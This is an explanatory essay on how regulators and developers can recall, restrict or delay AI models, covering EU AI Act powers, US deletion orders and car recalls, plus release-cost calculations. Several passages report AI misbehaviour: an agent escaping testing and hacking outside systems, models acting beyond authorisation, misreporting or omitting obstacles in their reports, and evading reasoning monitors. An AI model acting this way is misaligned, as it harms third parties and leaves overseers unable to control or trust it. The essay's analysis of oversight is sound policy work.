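Providers, the companies that put systems on the market under their own names, must also act without waiting for an order. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system if it has reason to consider that the system breaks the rules. A provider could therefore breach this duty by ignoring strong evidence of a violation, even if it never formally concluded that there was one.

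However, this duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), the amendment that delayed impact assessments, also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

The delay also weakens the national authorities. Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, but an authority that uses it must find a breach of the Act. Most of the rules that a high-risk system could break are not yet in force. Until December 2027, an authority probably could not use Article 79 against a hospital's hiring model that unfairly rejects people who have been ill, unless the model also broke a rule already in force. Rejected applicants would have to rely on other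 laws, such as anti-discrimination law.

The amendment also made the Commission's AI Office, rather than national authorities, solely responsible under the Act for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The AI Office can order a withdrawal or recall, and can fine a company that ignores an order up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

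### The steps towards recalling a model

The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models themselves. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that lawmakers designed as escalating steps. The Commission can first demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and the provider must give access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other means.

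The European Commission's *Article 93* page describes the last power, which is to request that a provider comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case.

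The standard of proof for a recall is vague. The Commission can request measures that reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". For a withdrawal or recall, the text requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". In practice, the Commission would want strong evidence before taking such a drastic step, since EU law requires its measures to be proportionate and a developer could challenge them in court.

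A provider that ignores the request risks a fine. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to withholding information or access, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for these failures. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently and give it a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

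A fine of 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue, or about one day's current revenue if the company's revenue has grown tenfold since the year used in the calculation. A developer that expected a recall to cost it months of revenue might prefer to pay the fine, although the Commission could fine it again if it continued to refuse. The daily penalties for systems like ChatGPT add pressure over time, but even at the highest rate they would take 219 days to reach 3% of annual turnover.

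### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor, models released before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. GPT-4o is one of these models, but OpenAI will have removed it from its standard API before then.

The AI Office prefers to start with informal technical dialogues with providers, which it calls its "first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It says it may use its formal powers if these dialogues are not sufficient. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

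Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made a recall more realistic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post summarising a Euronews report, says an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

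The Commission has since asked both companies for more details about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month. There was no public sign that the Commission had asked anyone to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. OpenAI had released both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra since the AI Office sent its first requests.

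Whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), is also disputed. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, so a company could argue that the rules do not apply to an unreleased model. However, Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to address systemic risks from development as well as use. Even if the Commission wins this argument, a recall would be a poor remedy because withdrawing a model from customers does not stop its developer from testing it.

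### Models inside other products

If the Commission asks a developer to recall a model and the developer agrees, an insurer that uses the model through an API loses access as soon as the developer switches it off. Article 93 gives the insurer no notice period in which to test a replacement, even if it has done nothing wrong.

Under the Act, a software company that has built its own copy of the model into an accounting program is a downstream provider. The Commission's request is addressed to the model's developer, so the software company does not have to obey it unless its contract with the developer requires it to. Without such a contract term, a national authority would have to take separate action against the accounting program and find that it breaks the Act.

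A complete recall is practically impossible once people have downloaded a model's weights. Someone who runs a copy for private purposes is not even a "deployer" under the Act, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

The developer can also keep offering a recalled model outside the EU, because the Act governs the EU market. This protects customers elsewhere from an EU decision they had no part in, but EU residents may still be able to reach the model by hiding their location.

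### Deletion orders in the United States

The US has no equivalent of Article 93. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has instead made some companies delete models as part of settlements over unfair or deceptive practices.

In 2021 the FTC completed a settlement with Everalbum, whose photo storage app had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and, within 90 days, the face recognition models it had built with users' pictures. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete models built with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

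The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid came closer to withdrawing a model because it was harmful. Rite Aid's face recognition had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. The company agreed not to use such technology for security for five years and to delete the images it had collected and any models developed from them. It also had to tell outside companies that held such material to delete it.

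These models were specialised, and losing them affected few people outside the companies. A general-purpose model may learn from billions of documents, and developers usually have no reliable way to remove what it learned from some of them without retraining it. An order to delete the whole model because a small share of its data was obtained unlawfully would affect every customer. But the FTC could not order deletion on this ground if the developer obtained its data lawfully, however dangerous the model was.

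### Recalls of driverless cars

US road safety law has a more developed recall procedure, which companies now use for the software in driverless cars. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days. It must also notify owners and provide a free remedy, which may be a software update.

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company paused its driverless service across the country. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars to correct how they responded after a collision.

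A company may have to issue a recall before it has a fix. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo issued two recalls on the same day in November 2026, one without a fix. An early recall is still useful because it makes the danger public and lets the company keep its cars out of the situations that cause it. AI developers could likewise announce a fault in a model and switch off the affected feature while they work on a fix.

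Car recalls work well partly because the manufacturer can identify every car, whereas nobody keeps a register of who has downloaded a model's weights.

### State law, a voluntary accord and a lawsuit

California could stop Cruise quickly because driverless cars need a permit, which the state can suspend. The state can also impose narrower limits. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure, but let them continue on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

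Language models need no such permit. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, but the law does not let anyone order a model off the market. States can also sue under general consumer protection laws. In October 2026, eight attorneys general did so, accusing OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not. If they win, a court could order changes to the product, but that may take years.

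The federal government has relied more on voluntary commitments, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Because the accord is voluntary, it gives the government no legal power to order a model's withdrawal, even if an auditor finds a reason for one.

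Federal officials can still act forcefully when another law applies. An order that concerned only access by foreign nationals led Anthropic to disable two models for all users in June 2026.

Private groups are asking a court to go further. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. They will have to persuade a judge that developing a risky technology is an unlawful business practice. A halt to development would not withdraw models already in use.

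### National blocks

Countries can block a service under laws that are not specifically about AI. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It had not finished its investigation, but it objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for using personal data in training, told users too little and did not check their ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after publishing more information about how it used data, adding an age check and giving people a way to object to the use of their data for training.

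South Korea took a milder measure against the Chinese company DeepSeek, which suspended new downloads of its app in February 2025 at the privacy regulator's request. People who already had the app could keep using it, so in the AI Act's terms this was closer to a withdrawal than a recall. Downloads resumed in late April, after DeepSeek changed how it handled users' data. During the suspension, anyone could still download and run the weights DeepSeek had published.

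Both restrictions ended within about ten weeks because the companies could meet the regulators' demands without retraining their models. A block over a dangerous ability could last much longer, since the developer might have to retrain the model and then convince the regulator that the ability was gone.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky studied the effects of Italy's block on ChatGPT by following more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. Italians' use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions rose over the same period, which suggests that some of them went back to ChatGPT.

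### Speed, proof and remaining copies

| Power | Speed | What officials or plaintiffs must show | What may stay in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU request to recall a model | No fixed deadline | That a recall is necessary and appropriate | Downloaded copies |
| EU national order against an AI system | Up to 15 working days after a finding | A risk and a breach of the Act | Copies the company cannot reach |
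| FTC deletion order | Often years, then about 90 days | An unfair or deceptive practice, unless the company settles | Copies outside the order's reach |
| US vehicle recall | Five working days to report; the repair may take longer | A safety defect | Vehicles without the update |
| Suspension of a California driving permit | Immediate | An unreasonable risk to public safety, among other grounds | The same cars in other states |
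| Italian data protection order | Immediate | A probable breach of privacy law | Access through foreign connections |
| US court injunction | Weeks to years | Usually unlawful conduct and a risk of serious harm | Depends on the order |

The fastest powers let an official act before an investigation is complete. They suit emergencies but carry the greatest risk of a mistake. California could suspend Cruise with little disruption to the public because people had other ways to travel. A sudden order against a model that thousands of businesses use would do more damage if it were wrong.

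### Too weak or too blunt

Critics who find the powers too weak point first to the EU's lack of staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter that Uuk describes, Pour Demain and other groups urge EU leaders to be willing to use every measure, up to removal from the market. They also object that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check those claims.

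More staff would make the Commission faster and better informed, but would not settle whether the Act covers models that are still in testing.

The opposite complaint is that a withdrawal harms too many people for one fault, because an insurer that uses the model safely would lose it along with a criminal who misuses it. Some customers might switch to an older model that is easier to jailbreak, or to a published one that no developer monitors. The threat of a recall could also discourage companies from reporting incidents voluntarily, although the Commission can fine a company that withholds information it has requested.

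Officials who know that a recall would disrupt thousands of businesses will hesitate to order one, and developers that expect this have less reason to fear a recall. The threat of a milder measure is therefore more credible. Article 93 of the EU AI Act also lets the Commission ask a developer to "restrict" a model, which could mean limiting it to vetted customers, much as California kept Waymo's cars off freeways without stopping the whole service. The Commission could request a restriction earlier and on weaker evidence than a recall, because a mistaken restriction would do less harm and be easier to reverse.

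## Deciding whether to release when withdrawal is difficult

A developer with a finished model can release it to everyone, release it in stages, or wait and test it further. Waiting delays the model's benefits, while an early release may include a fault that more testing would have caught. A fault does more harm the longer the model stays in use, so the best choice depends partly on how quickly the developer could withdraw it.

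### Comparing the three choices

Suppose a developer thinks its new model has a 10% chance of a serious fault. If the fault exists, it will do $20 million of harm a day once everyone has the model. Half of that harm is permanent. The developer can refund a wrong charge, for example, but it cannot make a leaked medical record private again. For simplicity, the calculation counts only the permanent half, $10 million a day. Each week of delay costs $10 million, mostly in benefits that users miss. Then

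expected cost = cost of delay + harm during any trial + (chance of a fault × share of faults missed × permanent harm per day × days until reverted)

Releasing immediately avoids any delay but leaves every remaining fault in place, so it costs $1 million for each day the developer would need to detect a fault and revert.

In a staged release, 5% of users get the model for two weeks, and the developer finds 60% of serious faults. Making the other 95% wait costs $19 million, and the expected harm during the trial is $0.7 million. After the trial, each day until the developer reverts the release adds $0.4 million.

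Six more weeks of testing would find 80% of serious faults. That would cost $60 million, plus $0.2 million for each day until reversion. The calculation excludes the time needed to repair a fault found before the full release.

| Days to detect a fault and revert | Release now | Release in stages | Wait and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5 million | $22 million | $61 million |
| 60 | $60 million | $44 million | $72 million |
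| 730 | $730 million | $312 million | $206 million |

With these numbers, an immediate release is cheapest if the developer can detect and revert a fault within about 33 days. A staged release is cheapest if this takes between about 33 and 200 days, and further testing is cheapest if it takes longer. The last row represents published weights that people keep using for two years. In that case, a staged release means offering the model through the developer's own service for two weeks before publishing the weights.

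The developer should also consider not publishing at all. Two years of use at $10 million a week would bring about $1 billion in benefits, so publishing after six weeks of tests is still worthwhile. If the permanent harm were $100 million a day, the expected cost even after those tests would be about $1.5 billion, which exceeds the benefits, so the developer should keep the weights private. It could still offer the model through its own service, where releasing it in stages and being able to revert it in five days would reduce the expected cost to about $46 million.

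The chance of a fault is the least certain number. If it were 1% instead of 10%, a staged release would cost $48 million and be the cheapest choice even for published weights. The reversion time is also uncertain, because it includes the time before anyone notices the fault. Anthropic took weeks to recognise that it was sending some Claude requests to the wrong servers.

### The value of keeping an option open

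Economists studied irreversible choices long before language models existed. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, 1974) considers whether to build on a natural area when nobody knows how much people will value it later. An owner who preserves the area can still build on it in ten years, but an owner who builds now cannot restore it. Arrow and Fisher showed that this loss of choice raises the expected benefits needed to justify building, even if the owner does not mind taking risks. *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Claude Henry, 1974) showed that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose irreversible actions too often.

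Publishing a model's weights is a similar choice. Suppose that publishing brings $100 million in benefits if the model is safe, which is 90% likely, and causes a net loss of $600 million if it is dangerous. Publishing immediately would produce an average gain of $30 million. The developer could instead run the model on its own service for three months, at a cost of $20 million, and learn whether it is dangerous. Publishing only if the model proved safe would raise the average gain to $70 million.

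The extra value comes entirely from what the developer learns. If it learned nothing in those three months, it would publish anyway and its average gain would fall to $10 million. The developer might learn very little from running more copies of a test that the model recognises, but an outside test can be worth a short delay, as SecureBio's was for GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer that can easily withdraw a model has less reason to wait, because it can also learn by releasing the model.

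### The people harmed by delay

The main objection to waiting is that delay also harms people, sometimes permanently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. Amodei nevertheless argues for slowing the improvement of AI so that work on preventing its risks can keep up.

The calculation can include these losses in the weekly cost of delay. If that cost were $100 million instead of $10 million, six weeks of extra testing would no longer be worthwhile even for published weights, though a two-week trial still would be.

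How much users lose from a delay depends on what they can use in the meantime. A programmer who already has GPT-6 Astra loses only the improvement that a newer model would bring. Delaying a model by a week probably delays a cure it helps develop by less than a week, because laboratory work and clinical trials take much of the time. The developer can lose more from a delay than society does, because customers who switch to an equally good competitor lose little, but the developer loses their business.

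### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was due to appear in ChatGPT and Codex in October. It was meant to carry out more complex tasks with less human help.

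Kanchwala writes in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said GPT-6.1 had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. These covered whether the model stayed within what it was authorised to do and how it reported the actions it had taken.

Both problems make a faulty release harder to undo. An agent that acts without permission may delete files or send messages, which increases the share of the harm that is permanent. An agent that misreports its actions makes its mistakes harder to notice. Suppose these problems raised the permanent share in the earlier calculation from 50% to 80% and the time to revert from five days to 30. The expected cost of an immediate release would rise from $5 million to $48 million, and a staged release would become the better choice.

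OpenAI also knew about the problems before the launch. A trial release helps a developer find unknown faults, but if the developer already knows of a serious fault, the trial exposes users to it for little new information.

The cancellation did not disrupt anyone's work, because customers still had GPT-6 Astra and none had adapted their software to GPT-6.1. OpenAI probably lost some publicity, since the news came a day before its annual developer conference (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

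In April 2025, OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update although some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. The GPT-6.1 decision is good evidence that poor alignment results can now stop a launch. But the warning about GPT-6.1 came from formal evaluations, so the decision does not show that testers' impressions would be enough to stop one.

### OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it confirmed the cancellation. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the system card's highlights, the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those involving agents' work. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting what it had done. For example, an agent might report that it had moved a company's records to a new database without mentioning that it could not open some of them.

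OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was also less resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-6 Astra, and adjusted the limits on what the new model would refuse. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It is the first model OpenAI has released to the public that meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet.

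The standard that separates the two decisions is unclear. If OpenAI's rule were that a new model must never report its work less honestly than the last one, GPT-6.2 should have failed too. OpenAI may have tolerated a small decline in honesty but not a large one, or it may have treated unauthorised actions as the decisive problem. It may also have decided that the stronger safeguards made up for the weaker results. To tell which, an outsider would need to know both models' scores on the same tests and how large a decline OpenAI will accept.

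Mowshowitz is unconvinced by the similar scores. He already considered GPT-6 Astra fairly misaligned and expects alignment tests to become more misleading as models improve. The same rate of misbehaviour can also cause more harm when people give a more capable model more important work.

### The last model or a fixed standard

Comparing a new model with the previous one has practical advantages. The developer can test both models with the same tasks and graders, so some errors in the test affect both results equally. The developer also knows how the old model behaved in real use.

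But the result depends on which model came before. GPT-6 Astra was a large improvement on Sol in many alignment tests, so GPT-6.1 could have been worse than GPT-6 Astra and still better than Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. GPT-6.1 might have passed if it had followed Sol directly.

Small declines can also accumulate. Suppose that each new model misbehaves 10% more often than the last, and that the tests are too small to detect the difference. After five releases, the misbehaviour rate will be 61% higher than at the start, although every model passed its comparison with the previous one.

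A fixed standard prevents this gradual decline. For example, a developer might release an agent only if it deletes data without permission in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks. By the rule of three, the developer would need to test the agent on 300,000 independent tasks without any such deletion to show this with 95% confidence, and the result would hold only if the agent behaved the same way in real use as in testing. Developers could use both methods, with a fixed limit for the worst behaviour and a comparison with the last model for everything else.

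OpenAI's framework already contains a broad fixed standard for severe harm. In September, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, although the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI can therefore release a model that reaches the threshold, but the model must have stronger safeguards, and OpenAI judges whether they are strong enough.

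OpenAI's framework is an internal policy, as Fortune (2026) notes, so the company can also change it. In April 2025, OpenAI revised the framework and lowered the priority of persuasion as a risk. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this seemed a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. The revised framework also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change and did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

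### Anthropic delays a training run

A developer can also slow down before it has a new model to release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, because it wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights. Amodei wrote that no incident prompted the decision, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

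Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improve. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable.

Security affects how easily Anthropic can withdraw a model, because the company could not shut down a stolen copy. Improving security before training puts protection in place before there is a model to steal.

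The delay will do much less to slow AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says this estimate is probably slightly too low. The group expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up while AI increasingly automates AI research, postponing the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks.

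One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pre-training other models and planned to spend the next six weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a false claim. Outsiders could check the claim more directly if Anthropic published how it used its computers before and during the pause.

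OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer after its models broke into Hugging Face. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August. Fortune reports that OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack.

### Competition between developers

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases, "but neither is stopping".

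Competition can also spread good practices. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then usually take more interest in those practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this effect but objects that Anthropic's success also encourages competitors to build more powerful models faster.

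The usual argument against a company stopping alone is that a less careful one would take the lead. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, gives the example of a company that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it develops AI quickly and a 60% chance if a competitor does. Such a company should continue. But every company can believe it is the most careful, and if they all do, most of them are wrong. The argument is also weaker against postponing a single release than against stopping all development, because the company can continue its research in the meantime.

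### Developers or an outside body

Developers have good reasons to want the final decision. They know their models best, can read internal records that outsiders may not see, and can cancel a launch within hours. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 without an order. An outside body would need similar access and enough experts. Its officials might also be too cautious, since the public would blame them for approving a dangerous model but might never notice the people harmed by a delay.

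However, developers do not bear all the harm their models cause. If the developer in the first example expects to pay for only a fifth of the permanent harm, it will prefer an immediate release whenever it could revert within about 160 days, even though a staged release is better for society if reverting takes more than 33 days. Legal liability closes only part of this gap.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Amodei also wants outside control. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to aircraft and argues that authorities should block or reverse a release that fails high safety standards. In his November essay, he proposes letting authorities block internal use and training too, under a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary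 decisions.

Lifland supports this power because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. He expects the judgements to be disputed, since the science of assessing AI risk is still weak. But for slowing AI development, his group prefers limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which do not require anyone to judge whether a particular model is safe.

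The case for having an outside authority decide on a release is strongest when the release is irreversible. If a company runs a model on its own computers, the authority could allow a small first release, examine the results and stop the model from reaching more people. But the authority would have to decide before a company publishes a model's weights, because publication cannot be undone.
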